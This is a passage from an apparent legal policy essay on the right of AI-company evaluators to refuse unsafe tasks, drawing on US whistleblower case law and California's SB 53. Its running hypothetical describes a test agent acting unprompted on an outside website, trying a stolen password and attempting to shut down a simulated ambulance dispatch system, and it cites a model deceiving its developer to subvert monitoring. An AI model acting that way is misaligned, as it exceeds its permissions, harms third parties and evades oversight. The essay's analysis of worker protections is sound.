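The evaluator at a frontier developer has none of these rights, and copying one of the clauses into an AI law might not help much. The nuclear clause is valuable because nuclear law is so detailed that a dangerous order is often also illegal. For example, the NRC limits how many hours safety staff may work, so a tired technician can cite a rule. No comparable American rule governs when a frontier developer may reconnect an agent to the internet.

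The existing binding rules mostly govern what companies publish and report. California's SB 53 holds large developers to their own safety frameworks, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A refusal clause tied to such rules would protect an evaluator who refused to hide a reportable incident or to write a misleading summary of test results. Whether it would protect refusing Monday's restart would still depend mostly on what the company had promised in its framework.

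American companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard, even where no specific standard applies to the product. An employee can therefore refuse to help conceal a danger that no regulator anticipated. A similar duty to report AI incidents would let an employee refuse to help conceal one, but not refuse to continue the work that creates the danger.

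The July 2026 proposal copies the federal employee clause by protecting refusals of orders that would require *the individual* to break the law. That wording suits a civil servant like Rainey, whose own authority was limited by the purchasing rules, but not an AI worker whose employer has the legal duty. The consumer clauses are probably the better model because they apply whenever the worker reasonably believes that the task itself is a violation, whoever is legally responsible for it.

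With better wording, the right to refuse would expand automatically as legislators added safety rules, though the wording itself would not create any. If California required developers to investigate an agent's unexplained behaviour before resuming a test, a clause covering state AI law would, from the day the rule took effect, protect an evaluator who refused to resume the test without that investigation. Legislators and regulators would still decide which risks are acceptable, which employers would prefer.

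The right could also shrink without any amendment to the refusal clause. The Great American draft proposed overriding state AI rules for three years. If Congress enacted such an override, the evaluator could lose the right to refuse a task.

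## What the worker must reasonably believe

A worker who refuses a task has to decide before knowing all the facts. Most of the laws described so far therefore protect a refusal based on a reasonable belief, although under Nejadian, California's section 1102.5 protects a refusal only if the task is actually illegal. How far a reasonable belief protects an AI worker depends on how good the worker's reasons must be and what the belief must be about.

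### Sincere and objective belief

The worker must actually hold the belief, and a reasonable person with the same training, experience and knowledge of the facts must be able to hold it too. The court in *Michael Gale v. U.S. Department of Labor* observed that by 2010 every other federal appeals court that had interpreted "reasonably believes" in America's main corporate fraud law required both parts.

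An evaluator who thinks the agent is harmless but refuses to restart it because they want to delay a release fails the sincere part, even if the logs would alarm anyone else. Sincere fear based only on a hunch does not meet the objective part.

The leading account of the test is *Sylvester v. Parexel International* (2011), a ruling by the Administrative Review Board, which decides whistleblower appeals for the Labor Department. At this stage of the case, the board took the workers' allegations as true. Parexel tested drugs at a Baltimore hospital for manufacturers such as AstraZeneca. In March 2006 Theresa Neuschafer, a research nurse, noticed that four charts lacked the times of the subjects' cognitive tests. A colleague filled the gaps with the current time.

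Neuschafer and Kathy Sylvester, who managed the unit's report forms, told managers that colleagues were recording false data. The study's coordinator told Neuschafer that it was "no big deal". Parexel dismissed Sylvester in June for not being a team player, and Neuschafer in August because her personality did not fit in.

Both women filed claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects workers at listed companies who report certain kinds of fraud and breaches of securities rules. A wrong time on a medical chart is not clearly fraud of those kinds or a breach of securities rules. A Labor Department judge dismissed their claims, partly because they had not described an actual violation of those laws.

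The board reversed the decision. It held that the act protects a worker whose belief is reasonable but mistaken, and that the worker doesn't have to prove the elements of fraud, such as intent or a loss to investors. A worker can also report a violation that hasn't happened yet, if known facts make it reasonable to think the violation is likely. The board sent the case back for evidence, so it did not decide whether the two women's belief was reasonable.

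Whether a belief is reasonable depends partly on the worker's expertise. The Administrative Review Board cited a case in which a court excused a worker with limited education for relying on the employer's assurances. The Board suggested that a legal expert might face a higher standard. An AI evaluator would likewise have to read the agent's logs as a competent evaluator would. A network engineer told to reconnect the same agent might reasonably believe the task is unsafe on weaker evidence.

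*Sylvester* is about reports, but the US Department of Labor board also applied the two-part test to a truck driver's refusal. There it excused a narrower kind of mistake. The driver was protected if the facts he reasonably believed when he refused would have made the trip a violation of safety law. A driver who wrongly thinks the brakes are faulty could therefore qualify, but one who misreads the brake regulation might not. The appeals court in *Koch Foods* was stricter still and required an actual violation.

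An evaluator could be wrong about the facts, by misreading a log as showing a stolen password, or about the law, by thinking that a harmless automated visit to a website is a crime. A clause like the consumer product clause, which protects a worker who "reasonably believes" that a task is unlawful, is broad enough to excuse both mistakes.

### Illegality, danger or a defined event

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks with a little jailbreaking. The company's evaluators think the attacks could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that employees consider easy to bypass, and it publicly misrepresents the test results. Suppose an engineer there refuses to release the model.

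If the law protects only a belief that the task is illegal, the engineer would have trouble qualifying. Bullock and Arnold think a prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but they say it is highly uncertain whether the conduct would be illegal. They wrote before SB 53, which bans misleading statements. That ban would help an employee who refused to write the false statement more than one who refused to release the model.

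A law that protects a belief in a substantial and specific danger would suit the engineer much better, because the tests identify a particular capability and the harm it could do. The term a law uses may not show whether it covers that belief. In the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, "AI violation" includes a poor response to such a danger. A federal bill described in Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* uses the same term only for violations of federal law and regulations.

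When the worker's belief must concern a defined AI event, protection depends on how the law defines that event. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, in the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this leaves out attacks directed by a person, however large. The engineer fears an attack in which criminals direct the model, which the definition doesn't cover.

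SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" would be an even worse basis for a refusal. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm to have already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, but excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, where an evaluator is most likely to see it. A refusal clause could instead follow *Sylvester* and cover an event that the worker reasonably believes is likely.

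### What makes a danger substantial and specific

In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that her force had too few officers. The government dismissed her in July 2004. The Merit Systems Protection Board ruled against her because it considered the matter a policy question on which reasonable people could differ.

In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that this was the wrong test, because a policy that reasonable people support can still endanger the public. The court said that the likelihood of harm and how soon it may come affect whether a danger is specific, while the severity of the harm affects whether it is substantial. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should not qualify. The court cited a Senate report's example of a nuclear engineer who says that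 a reactor's cooling system is inadequate. The engineer would be protected, but an environmental official who says only that the agency should do more would not.

When the case came back to the Federal Circuit, *Chambers v. DOI* (2010) protected Chambers's statement that accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. She had identified a place, a cause and a harm that had already occurred. The decision did not protect her disclosure that she had asked for $8 million more. According to Federal News Network's *The unusual case of the Park Police firing* (2011), she returned to her job seven years after losing it.

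Past harm isn't essential. The Federal Circuit also listed earlier successful cases, including one in which a body armour designer warned that real mines were far more powerful than the threat he had been told to design for. An evaluator who says the company tested its safeguards only against weak attacks is making much the same complaint. The federal cases all concerned disclosures. New York's law uses the same phrase for refusals, and its courts could follow this reading but don't have to.

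### *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical*

Dr Grace Pierce directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho, a pharmaceutical company. In 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid treatment for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The proposed formula contained saccharin, a sweetener some scientists suspected of causing cancer. The team agreed the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months.

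By the end of March everyone but Pierce had decided to go ahead anyway, apparently on instructions from the marketing division. Ortho would ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug on people. Pierce objected in a memo, then told her supervisor, Dr Samuel Pasquale, that continuing would violate her understanding of the Hippocratic oath. He took her off the project and asked her to choose another. Her salary would have stayed the same, but she felt he was demoting her. She resigned in June, after he criticised her competence and productivity, and later sued.

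In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey assumed that Pierce had lost her job because of the dispute over loperamide. The court created a new right to sue over a dismissal that violates a clear mandate of public policy. Such a mandate could come from legislation, regulations, court decisions or, in some cases, a professional code of ethics. The court still ruled against Pierce, by six votes to one, without a trial.

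Pierce had not said that the formula was dangerous. When a lawyer asked whether she had thought it unsafe, she answered, "No. I didn't know," and called the question controversial. Her own lawyer conceded that she would not ask a jury to decide whether saccharin was safe. The majority also stressed that Ortho had not yet applied to the FDA and could not test the drug on people without its approval, so Pierce could not have harmed anyone by continuing to work. The majority said the case would have been "far different" if the FDA had refused approval and Ortho had insisted on human tests. The oath's general promise to do no harm did not forbid laboratory work and paperwork.

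The majority feared "chaos" if a single doctor's conscience could determine whether a research project continued. Justice Morris Pashman replied in his dissent that Pierce had not claimed that power. She wanted only to stay out of the project without losing her job, and Ortho had continued it by reassigning staff.

Pashman accepted the new rule but thought Pierce should have had a chance to show at trial that she met it. He cited the Nuremberg Code, two versions of the Declaration of Helsinki and the American Medical Association's guidelines, all of which restrict risky experiments on people. He doubted that FDA review was enough, since the agency might never learn that a safer formula was possible. He also asked whether Pierce had to wait until the first infant was about to receive a drug with 44 times the saccharin concentration allowed in a soft drink. The majority denied requiring imminent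 harm and said it mattered more that Pierce had not alleged that preparing and filing the application was unethical.

### When AI researchers disagree

Suppose eight researchers at a frontier developer have tested whether a model gives useful help with making a dangerous virus. Seven conclude that it adds little to what a textbook provides. The eighth, a virologist, thinks it would solve a problem that usually stops beginners, and refuses to prepare the model for release.

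Under the majority's reasoning in *Pierce*, the virologist would lose by saying only that the model's safety was controversial. Saying that the model was dangerous, and bringing the test results to prove it, would overcome that objection. But the virologist would still need a clear mandate of public policy. Pashman found one in professional codes of ethics, which would be hard to do here because AI research is not a licensed profession and has no ethical code with the standing of those he cited.

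The majority's reliance on the FDA is much less convincing for AI, because American law does not generally require a regulator to approve a model before a company releases it. If the virologist's task is the last step before release, there may be no check from outside the company. *Pierce* is a closer match if the task is to design another round of tests, since continuing would probably harm nobody.

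Pashman's point about reassignment also applies, because the other seven can prepare the release. The point would be weaker if only the virologist could do the work.

A statute that protected reasonable beliefs about danger would give the virologist a better chance. Being outnumbered seven to one would be evidence against the belief, but a court would have to decide whether a competent virologist could hold it. *Chambers* shows that a danger can qualify even when the decision behind it is debatable. In one aviation case, the US Department of Labor board protected a pilot who refused to fly with a faulty door mechanism. The board found the pilot's concern still reasonable, even though the rules allowed the repair to wait and the employer had tried to persuade the pilot that the aircraft was safe.

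By contrast, the pipeline welder in OSHA's example lost protection after a manager investigated and adequately explained why the work was safe. The virologist should therefore be able to say what the seven colleagues' tests missed, because ignoring their data would make the belief look much less reasonable.

### A 1 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths

AI researchers often express such worries as probabilities. Suppose the virologist estimates a 1 per cent chance that releasing the model will lead to an attack that kills 1,000 people, and otherwise expects no deaths. The expected toll is the probability multiplied by the number of deaths:

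0.01 × 1,000 = 10 deaths.

The expected death toll helps compare risks, but it does not determine whether the law protects a refusal. A certainty of ten deaths has the same expected toll as a one in 100,000 chance of a million deaths.

SB 53's threshold applies to the size of the possible incident. The virologist's scenario exceeds it because 1,000 people could die, which is more than 50, even though the expected toll is ten. Ten certain deaths would fall short unless enough other people were seriously injured or the damage exceeded $1 billion. If a court wrongly compared the expected toll with the threshold, the virologist would need to show a probability above 5 per cent, because 5 per cent of 1,000 is 50.

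Even if the deaths exceed the threshold, they must arise from a single incident, so 1,000 unrelated deaths over several years would not count. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and the California Legislature did not specify whether a 1 per cent risk is material. LawAI worries that a test requiring such difficult calculations will discourage people from speaking up.

The expected toll also does not show that a danger is specific. It is calculated by multiplying probability by harm, so a huge harm can make up for a tiny probability, while the court in *Chambers* considered likelihood and severity separately. The toll is also the same whether the 1 per cent is a guess or comes from trials in which novices used the model, combined with data on past attacks, but only the second gives a court evidence to examine.

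The British and railroad rules require the danger to be imminent, which the calculation can't show because it contains no date. The expected toll is ten whether the attack would come next week or sometime in the next 30 years.

Colleagues may also disagree about the inputs. If the other seven put the probability at 0.1 per cent, the expected toll on their estimate is one death. Both estimates could be reasonable, and a court applying a reasonable belief test would not have to choose between them.

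### How the evaluator's evidence changes the answer

The cases in the table differ in what the evaluator knows on Monday, when the manager orders the restart. In every case, the evaluator is sincere and the law excuses reasonable mistakes.

| Evidence on Monday | Belief that the restart would break the law | Belief in a substantial and specific danger | Belief in a catastrophic risk under SB 53 |
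|---|---|---|---|
| One unexplained action on an outside website | Weak | Weak | Very weak |
| Logs show that the agent tried a stolen password on an online shop | Stronger, because of computer crime law | Weak, because the threat is to property | Very weak |
| In 4 of 20 offline reruns, the agent tried to shut down a simulated ambulance dispatch system | Stronger | Strong | Arguable, if a shutdown could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people |
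| The same reruns, but engineers have found the cause, fixed it and shown the evaluator the results | Weak | Weak | Weak |

The reruns help because they show how often the agent misbehaves. If it misbehaves in 20 per cent of runs, and each run is independent, the chance of at least one attempt in ten live runs is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The company could reply that the live agent might behave differently from the simulated one, or that the attempt would fail, but the evaluator would no longer be relying on speculation.

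New information affects later refusals more than earlier ones. Suppose an evaluator refuses a task on Monday because of an AI system's behaviour, and engineers discover on Wednesday that a harmless software bug caused it. Monday's refusal can still have been reasonable, but an evaluator who kept refusing on Thursday would have to explain what was wrong with the engineers' account.

SB 53 sets different standards for using its internal reporting channel and for suing over retaliation. An evaluator whose only evidence was the unexplained action could use a large developer's anonymous channel, which requires a good-faith belief. But the section on retaliation, which FindLaw reproduces, requires "reasonable cause to believe". As LawAI points out, a worker could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under that section if the company punished them. A refusal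 clause should use the same standard for when a worker may refuse and when they are protected from retaliation.

### How strict the test should be

The fear that staff could veto projects is most serious if the law accepts any sincere calculation of risk. A researcher who believes there is a 1 per cent chance that advanced AI will kill all eight billion people would calculate an expected toll of 80 million deaths, and could cite that figure to refuse almost any assignment. Pashman replies that the company can reassign the work, but this is less reassuring if half the team makes the same calculation.

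A strict test has the opposite fault. If workers must prove that harm will follow, the law will mostly protect those who warn of dangers already known. Chambers could point to past accidents, but a worker who fears the first serious accident of a new kind cannot. The board in *Sylvester* reasoned similarly about fraud, saying that Congress wanted to catch it at its earliest stages.

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends protecting reports of danger, however the harm might come about, if someone with similar expertise in the same circumstances would believe the report. It recommends protecting refusals only when an order would require breaking the law. The virologist's refusal would therefore be unprotected if the company's plan is dangerous but legal.

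A better compromise would be lenient about proof but strict about the connection between the task and the danger. The worker would have to identify what could go wrong, how the task would make it more likely, and what evidence supports the belief. The test would set no minimum death toll, and colleagues' disagreement would count as evidence but would not decide the case. The researcher who fears all advanced AI would fail this test for most assignments. Pierce would probably still lose, because she would not say that the formula was dangerous, but the virologist's case would deserve a hearing.

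## Telling the employer the reason, or making a protected disclosure instead

A worker who refuses a task for good reasons can still lose protection by not telling the employer what they are. Several of the refusal clauses for dangerous and unlawful work require workers to give their reason, and Minnesota's requirement covers employers in general. Minnesota Statutes' *181.932 Disclosure of Information by Employees* (2025) lets a worker refuse an order that they have "an objective basis in fact" to believe is illegal, provided they tell the employer that this is why they are refusing.

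A clause based on an AI event would let the evaluator either tell the employer the reason for refusing or make a protected disclosure, for example to a regulator. A long series of Labor Department decisions about truck drivers and nuclear workers is the best guide to what would count as telling the employer.

### Who must know, and in what form

An evaluator who refuses a task would normally explain why to the manager who gave the order. If an executive or the personnel department will decide what happens to the evaluator, the explanation needs to reach them too. The US Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ STAA Whistleblower Digest*, which summarises decisions under the truck drivers' law, describes how an Atlas Tours driver lost his case after turning down a trip. The supervisor who dismissed him had heard only that he "felt that he was over the hours of DOT", meaning the Department of Transportation's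 limits on hours. Nobody had told the supervisor about an extra trip outside the itinerary, or that the driver was too tired to drive safely.

Telling co-workers is a poor substitute for telling a supervisor. The Administrative Review Board held that a man named Harrison had not made a protected complaint when he put red tags on trailers with safety defects, because the tags were messages to colleagues rather than supervisors. An appeals court upheld the result in 2004 on other grounds. An evaluator who posts a warning only in the team's chat channel takes a similar risk, unless the manager reads the channel.

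Workers supplied by another company may not know whom to tell. In *Tritt v. Fluor Constructors* (1993), a contract worker at a nuclear plant had no foreman and took directions from the plant. Near the end of one shift, particles that might have been radioactive fell where he was working. The next morning he told a union steward and a plant supervisor that the site had no air monitor and no radiation safety technician, and he refused to go back. A Labor Department judge ruled against him, partly because he went to the steward and partly because he didn't check whether anyone had fixed the problem overnight. According to the US Department of Labor's nuclear digest, the Secretary of Labor reversed the decision because he had clearly told people on the site about his concerns. An outside tester at an AI company could likewise tell the manager directing the tests, and would be wise to copy in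 their own employer.

Notice can be spoken, as the board confirmed for nuclear safety concerns in *Williams v. Mason & Hanger* (2002), a case about nuclear weapons workers. But spoken notice is easy to deny. The complaints section of the *USDOL/OALJ STAA Whistleblower Digest* (2015) describes a driver who lost because he had no evidence for his claim that he had complained to management. A short email after the conversation would have given him that evidence.

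Routine paperwork may give the employer enough notice. A driver for National Minerals gave adequate notice by listing his truck's defects in the inspection report that company policy required after each trip. An evaluator's incident ticket could also be adequate if it describes the hazard and the right people receive it. It doesn't matter that reporting hazards is part of the evaluator's job, since the board held in 2012 that drivers' safety complaints count even when their duties include making them.

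Silent protest does not count as a complaint. Calhoun, a UPS driver who disagreed with the company's inspection methods, carried out longer inspections while his supervisor watched. He argued that his earlier complaints made it obvious he was protesting, but a federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2009. An evaluator who ran the tests with internet access off without saying why, hoping the manager would recognize the objection, would be in much the same position.

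### How much detail is enough

In *Mason & Hanger*, the board required a worker's concern to relate to a specific practice, condition, directive or occurrence, but the worker didn't have to cite a law or prove a violation. The board reasoned that requiring people who handle nuclear weapons to cite legal authority would work against the aim of preventing accidents. The Secretary of Labor had taken the same view of truck drivers' complaints in 1987.

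Minnesota's wording requires slightly more, because the worker must convey that they think the order is illegal. Describing a danger may not be enough, although the worker doesn't have to name the statute. A Californian worker can refuse without giving any reason but, under Nejadian, must identify the law later in court. When refusing, it is therefore more useful to describe the facts fully than to guess at a section number.

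A worker may also have to explain why earlier answers were unsatisfactory. In *Wilson v. Bechtel* (1988), a worker refused to enter a nuclear plant's containment area without a respirator. He had asked general safety questions, and the company had answered them several times. The Secretary held that unless he said more specifically why he would be in danger, the company could reasonably conclude that it had dealt with his concerns. This refusal and Tritt's both came before Congress wrote the nuclear notice condition in 1992, but they still illustrate what an employer can and cannot act on.

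Truck drivers have often lost their cases because their statements were true but too general. The table pairs some of these statements with similar ones an evaluator might make. The Johnson and Toland cases were about complaints rather than refusals.

| Case | What the driver communicated | What was missing | An evaluator's equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Smith v. Specialized Transportation* (1992) | She was "too stressed out" to drive, at the end of an angry argument about where to leave her bus | That she couldn't drive safely | "I can't deal with this test today." |
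| *Stout v. Yellow Freight* (2003) | He was ill and fatigued | How ill he was, and that his driving would be dangerous | "I'm not comfortable with this run." |
| *Barr v. ACW Truck Lines* (1992) | He preferred shorter trips now that he was older | Any safety concern | "I'd rather work on offline tests." |
| *Mace v. Ona Delivery* (1992) | He was frustrated about extra assignments and getting a headache | The defects in his vehicle | "This isn't my job, and I'm swamped." |
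| *Johnson v. Econo Steel* (2009) | He wanted to discuss an 860-mile trip | Any concern about breaking the rules on hours | "Can we talk about the restart?" |
| *Toland v. Keystone Freight* (2005) | He asked what the company's policy was on driving over the legal hours | A complaint about the policy | "What's our rule on internet access?" |

Many people would use the evaluator's phrases to turn down a task politely, especially when speaking to their boss. A notice condition therefore favours workers who are blunt or who have spoken to a lawyer.

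A worker doesn't lose protection for a refusal by also having another grievance. In *Taylor v. Broadhead* (1992), a driver refused a trip with a slow co-driver who tended to doze at the wheel. He also resented doing more of the driving for the same pay, but the Secretary of Labor still protected him because he had complained about the safety problem. An evaluator who is also angry about weekend work would do better to raise that in a separate email.

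### The case for notice, and when to excuse it

In *LeBlanc v. Fogleman Truck Lines* (1989), the Secretary explained that drivers must speak up so that the employer can correct the hazard in time and fewer people will refuse in bad faith. Mace's employer, for example, would have found him another vehicle or arranged repairs if he had mentioned the defects. An AI company might likewise be willing to assign the evaluator offline tests, or might already know that a harmless bug caused the agent's behaviour.

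Telling the employer the reason can also help the worker, because the employer may then have to respond. In *Tritt*, the Secretary read earlier decisions as requiring an employer to investigate and give an adequate explanation once a worker has stated a safety reason. The plant had done neither.

The argument against requiring workers to give their reason is that it exposes them to retaliation when they refuse a task. They have to tell a manager, often in writing, that they think the manager's order is dangerous or illegal. One AI employee quoted by Wilson and colleagues expected using official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. The risk is greater for employees on work visas, who may lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their job. Ganz and Koch note that many AI workers are on such visas.

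A worker can also lose protection by not telling the employer that he is refusing work and that safety is the reason. In *LaRosa v. Barcelo Plant Growers* (1996), a driver on his first day alone had been on duty for almost fifteen hours when he phoned the dispatcher, who told him to bring the truck back. He did so and went home. His next run was due to start four hours later, at 3 a.m. He didn't turn up, and the company fired him. He argued that the dispatcher knew the situation and should not have expected him. The board said it could not assume that the company knew he was refusing, or that safety was the reason. But it sent the case back for a judge to consider whether the phone call was a protected complaint.

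*LaRosa* matters for the evaluator because the company already knows what the agent did and stopped the tests because of it. But an employer can know about a hazard without knowing that a particular worker has refused a task because of it, and a court that followed *LaRosa* might not infer knowledge of the refusal from knowledge of the hazard. A fair statute would excuse notice only when the employer knew about the hazard and knew that the worker had refused because of it.

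The Labor Department also excuses drivers when speaking up is impossible or futile. In *LeBlanc*, the driver tried several times to tell the company about needed repairs but failed through no fault of his own. The Secretary reasoned that a strict rule would reward employers who made themselves hard to reach. In *Zessin v. ASAP Express* (1993), a warehouse fire had left a truck with smoke-stained windows and warped mirrors. When the driver raised this, his supervisor walked away. The driver tried to fix the problems himself, then asked for a different truck for the return trip. The Secretary held that he didn't have to keep seeking repairs when that wasn't feasible.

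Railroad workers must notify their employer only "where possible", as OSHA's copy of the law shows, but Minnesota's statute makes no exception for workers who can't give notice. An AI clause should include one, because a manager who orders a test by message just before boarding a long flight may be unreachable until the test is over.

### Making a protected disclosure instead

Explaining a refusal to a manager is hardest when the manager is the suspected wrongdoer. If the evaluator's manager had deleted the log of the agent's action and then ordered the restart, saying "I'm refusing because you deleted the log" would alert the person with the most reason to destroy any remaining copies. The clause's disclosure option would let the evaluator decline without explaining and send the evidence to someone else.

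A worker could still make a protected disclosure to someone inside the company. Senator Grassley's text of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect internal reports as well as reports to officials. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* explains that the internal recipient need not be a supervisor. Ganz and Koch recommend an anonymous internal channel independent of executives and the legal department, preferably overseen by the board of directors.

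A nuclear industry case shows why it helps if workers can report to someone other than their supervisor. In *Kester v. Carolina Power & Light* (2003), a worker told company officials that his supervisor had tried to blackmail him into taking the blame for falsified access clearances. He wanted to answer a federal investigator honestly without fear of his supervisor. The Administrative Review Board held that the law protected his report.

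The disclosure option works only if the disclosure itself qualifies for protection. If the evaluator wrote to California's Attorney General about one unexplained action on a website, the report would probably not show a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Unless it also revealed a violation of that act, or another law covered it, the refusal would meet neither half of the condition, because the evaluator would have made no protected disclosure and given the employer no reason. Notice to the employer, by contrast, only has to state the basis for the refusal.

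Secrecy also makes an evaluator's refusal to run a test look like ordinary insubordination to a manager who doesn't know the reason for it. In *Palazzolo v. PST Vans* (1993), a driver lost because he couldn't show that the company knew, when it dismissed him, that pain and medication were part of his reason for refusing to drive. According to Casemine's commentary on a railroad case brought by a man named Berberich, the parties also disputed whether an official knew of his alleged protected activity, but the appeals court didn't decide that question because it found that he had never refused to work.

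Some statutes make it easier for a worker to link a disclosure to a punishment. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2024) reproduces a 2009 law on federal stimulus money that lists two kinds of evidence for this link: that the official knew of the disclosure, or that the punishment followed soon enough for a reasonable person to see a connection. An AI law with that wording would let the evaluator rely on timing, but the company would have a strong reply if the manager did not know of the disclosure.

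It would be unfair to hold employers liable for punishing refusals they could not have recognised as protected. It would be better to let the worker give a bare notice: "I am declining this task for a reason the law protects, and I have reported it to an authorised recipient." The employer would then know to take advice before punishing anyone, without learning what the worker had reported or to whom. However, the employer could not fix the danger until the recipient passed on the details, so a statute could limit bare notice to cases in which the worker reasonably suspects the managers concerned, or fears that they would destroy evidence.

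Threatening to make a disclosure protects a worker much less reliably than making one. In *Carter v. Marten Transport* (2008), the law protected a driver who threatened to call the federal trucking regulator about his truck's safety and then called it from the company's break room. On the same day, the board ruled against another driver, who had never filed anything. When asked why he kept arriving late, he had sworn at his company's president and threatened to "go to the DOT."

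### A notice for the evaluator

If the evaluator has no reason to suspect the manager of wrongdoing, telling the manager is the better choice. The evaluator could send this email on Monday, with a copy to the head of safety:

> I am declining your instruction to restart the agent tests with internet access on. In the last run, the agent took an action on an outside website that nobody had told it to take, and we still don't know why. I believe that if we restart it now, it could break into other people's computer systems, which could cause serious harm and break the law. Please keep internet access off until someone has found and fixed the cause, or explain why the connection is safe. I can run the same tests offline today, and I will reconsider if you send me new findings. The logs are in the team's restricted folder, so I have left the technical details out of this message.

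"I am declining" states the refusal clearly, which LaRosa never did. It also identifies the exact instruction being refused, so the company can't later claim the evaluator had stopped working altogether.

The description of the agent's action gives the manager something to investigate and contains only what the evaluator knows. If the logs showed an attempt to use a stolen password, the evaluator should add that, because it would make the next sentence far more convincing.

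That sentence connects the task to the harm. It includes both danger and illegality because the statutes differ on which matters, and it uses "could" because the evaluator doesn't know what the agent will do. If the company promised in its safety framework to investigate before tests resumed, the evaluator should mention the promise here, since breaking it might violate SB 53.

The request to keep access off is included because the truck drivers' rule requires a worker who fears injury to seek a correction. In *Cleary v. Flint Ink* (1996), a driver who feared that a partly filled liquid load would slosh on winter roads lost because he never asked the company to change the load. *LeBlanc* limits this requirement to refusals based on fear of injury, but the Labor Department still normally expects drivers who refuse illegal trips to give the reason.

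Offering to run the tests offline shows that the evaluator isn't avoiding work, and gives the manager an easy way to agree. The evaluator would need to keep the promise to reconsider, because drivers and nuclear workers can lose protection once the employer has investigated and adequately explained why the task is safe. An evaluator who ignored a good explanation on Tuesday would therefore be in a much weaker position than on Monday.

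The last sentence keeps the email harmless if somebody forwards it.

### Trade secrets, classified facts and confidentiality agreements

Emailing a manager who already has access to the logs is unlikely to breach a confidentiality agreement, but disclosing to a regulator is riskier. Wilson and colleagues report that one AI employee said using government channels would have breached the agreements the employee had signed. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against whistleblowers, but LawAI observes that they can deter people even when a court might not uphold them.

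SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts to prevent the disclosures it protects. Bloomberg Government, apparently describing this ban, says it covers agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly. But the act protects disclosures only to the state Attorney General, federal authorities, and people in the company with authority over the worker or the power to deal with the problem, so it doesn't cover a post on social media. Minnesota's law helps less because it doesn't permit disclosures that would violate other laws.

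A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect. Wilson and colleagues suggest that a company's safety testing methods might qualify, but a finding of substantial risk might not. The evaluator could therefore tell a regulator that the agent tried to enter an outside system in four of 20 runs without describing how the company trained it.

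If a report has to include trade secrets, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose them in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. LawAI notes that this immunity applies only when the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An evaluator who reports a danger that breaks no law may therefore have no immunity under the act, even if an AI whistleblower statute protects their job. Legislators should close that gap in the same bill as the refusal clause.

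Protecting every disclosure could do harm. LawAI warns that an overly broad law could let a company obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone with access to them. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. If the evaluator had found a prompt that made the agent attack hospitals, the notice should mention the attacks but leave out the prompt.

Workers need similar care when gathering evidence. In *Mosbaugh v. Georgia Power* (1995), a nuclear worker had secretly made hundreds of hours of recordings at work. The Secretary of Labor protected the recordings as evidence for a safety complaint because they were lawful. In California, however, recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent is generally a crime. Copying model files to a personal laptop would be worse. An evaluator who wants to preserve logs should ask a lawyer how.

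Workers have the fewest options when the work is classified. An evaluator testing a model for the Pentagon can share classified details only with people cleared to receive them, over approved systems, and a state attorney general's office may have nobody who qualifies. These disclosures usually go to the agency's inspector general. The evaluator can still decline the task in an unclassified message by naming the test, saying that the reason concerns safety, and offering to explain in a secure room. A refusal clause should treat that message as sufficient notice, because otherwise the evaluator might have to choose between losing protection and committing a crime.

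## How soon the notice or disclosure must come

Suppose the evaluator tells the manager only "I'm not doing that" on Monday and sends a full explanation on Wednesday, after the company has dismissed them. Even if the explanation is excellent, whether it counts depends on the timing condition, which sets how soon a worker must give notice or make a disclosure.

### Before, during or after the refusal

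Most existing laws set no deadline, but their wording indicates when the notice must come. A truck driver who fears injury "must have sought" a repair, so the request has to come before the refusal. Minnesota protects a worker who tells the employer that the order "is being refused for that reason", a phrase already in Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *2006 Minnesota Statutes* (2006). The present tense suggests that the explanation should accompany the refusal. The Department of Energy's rule for its contractor-run laboratories calls for a request for correction before the refusal and a report within 30 days after it.

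Advance notice is best for the employer, who may be able to fix the problem before losing any work. It places little burden on the worker if the order arrives a day ahead. If the manager is standing at the evaluator's desk, there is little difference between explaining before the refusal and explaining during it. Workers can also still explain after refusing if they remain at the site. OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* advises workers to ask for a correction or other work, say that they won't do the task until the employer corrects the hazard, and stay at the site until ordered to leave.

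Allowing workers to give notice after they refuse helps those who are right to stop but can't yet explain why. An evaluator might see in ten seconds that a log looks wrong but need an afternoon to find the stolen password in it. Employers will worry that someone who refused out of boredom will think of a safety reason only when facing dismissal. A dated note or a message to a colleague, written at the time of the refusal, would help an honest worker answer that suspicion.

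### When the clock starts

A time limit could run from the order, the refusal or the moment the worker forms the belief, and these can be days apart.

If the time limit ran from the order, it would expire for some workers before they had a reason to refuse. Suppose the manager says at 10 a.m. on Monday that the agent must go back online on Friday, and the evaluator sees alarming new logs on Thursday afternoon. A 72-hour limit would have expired that morning.

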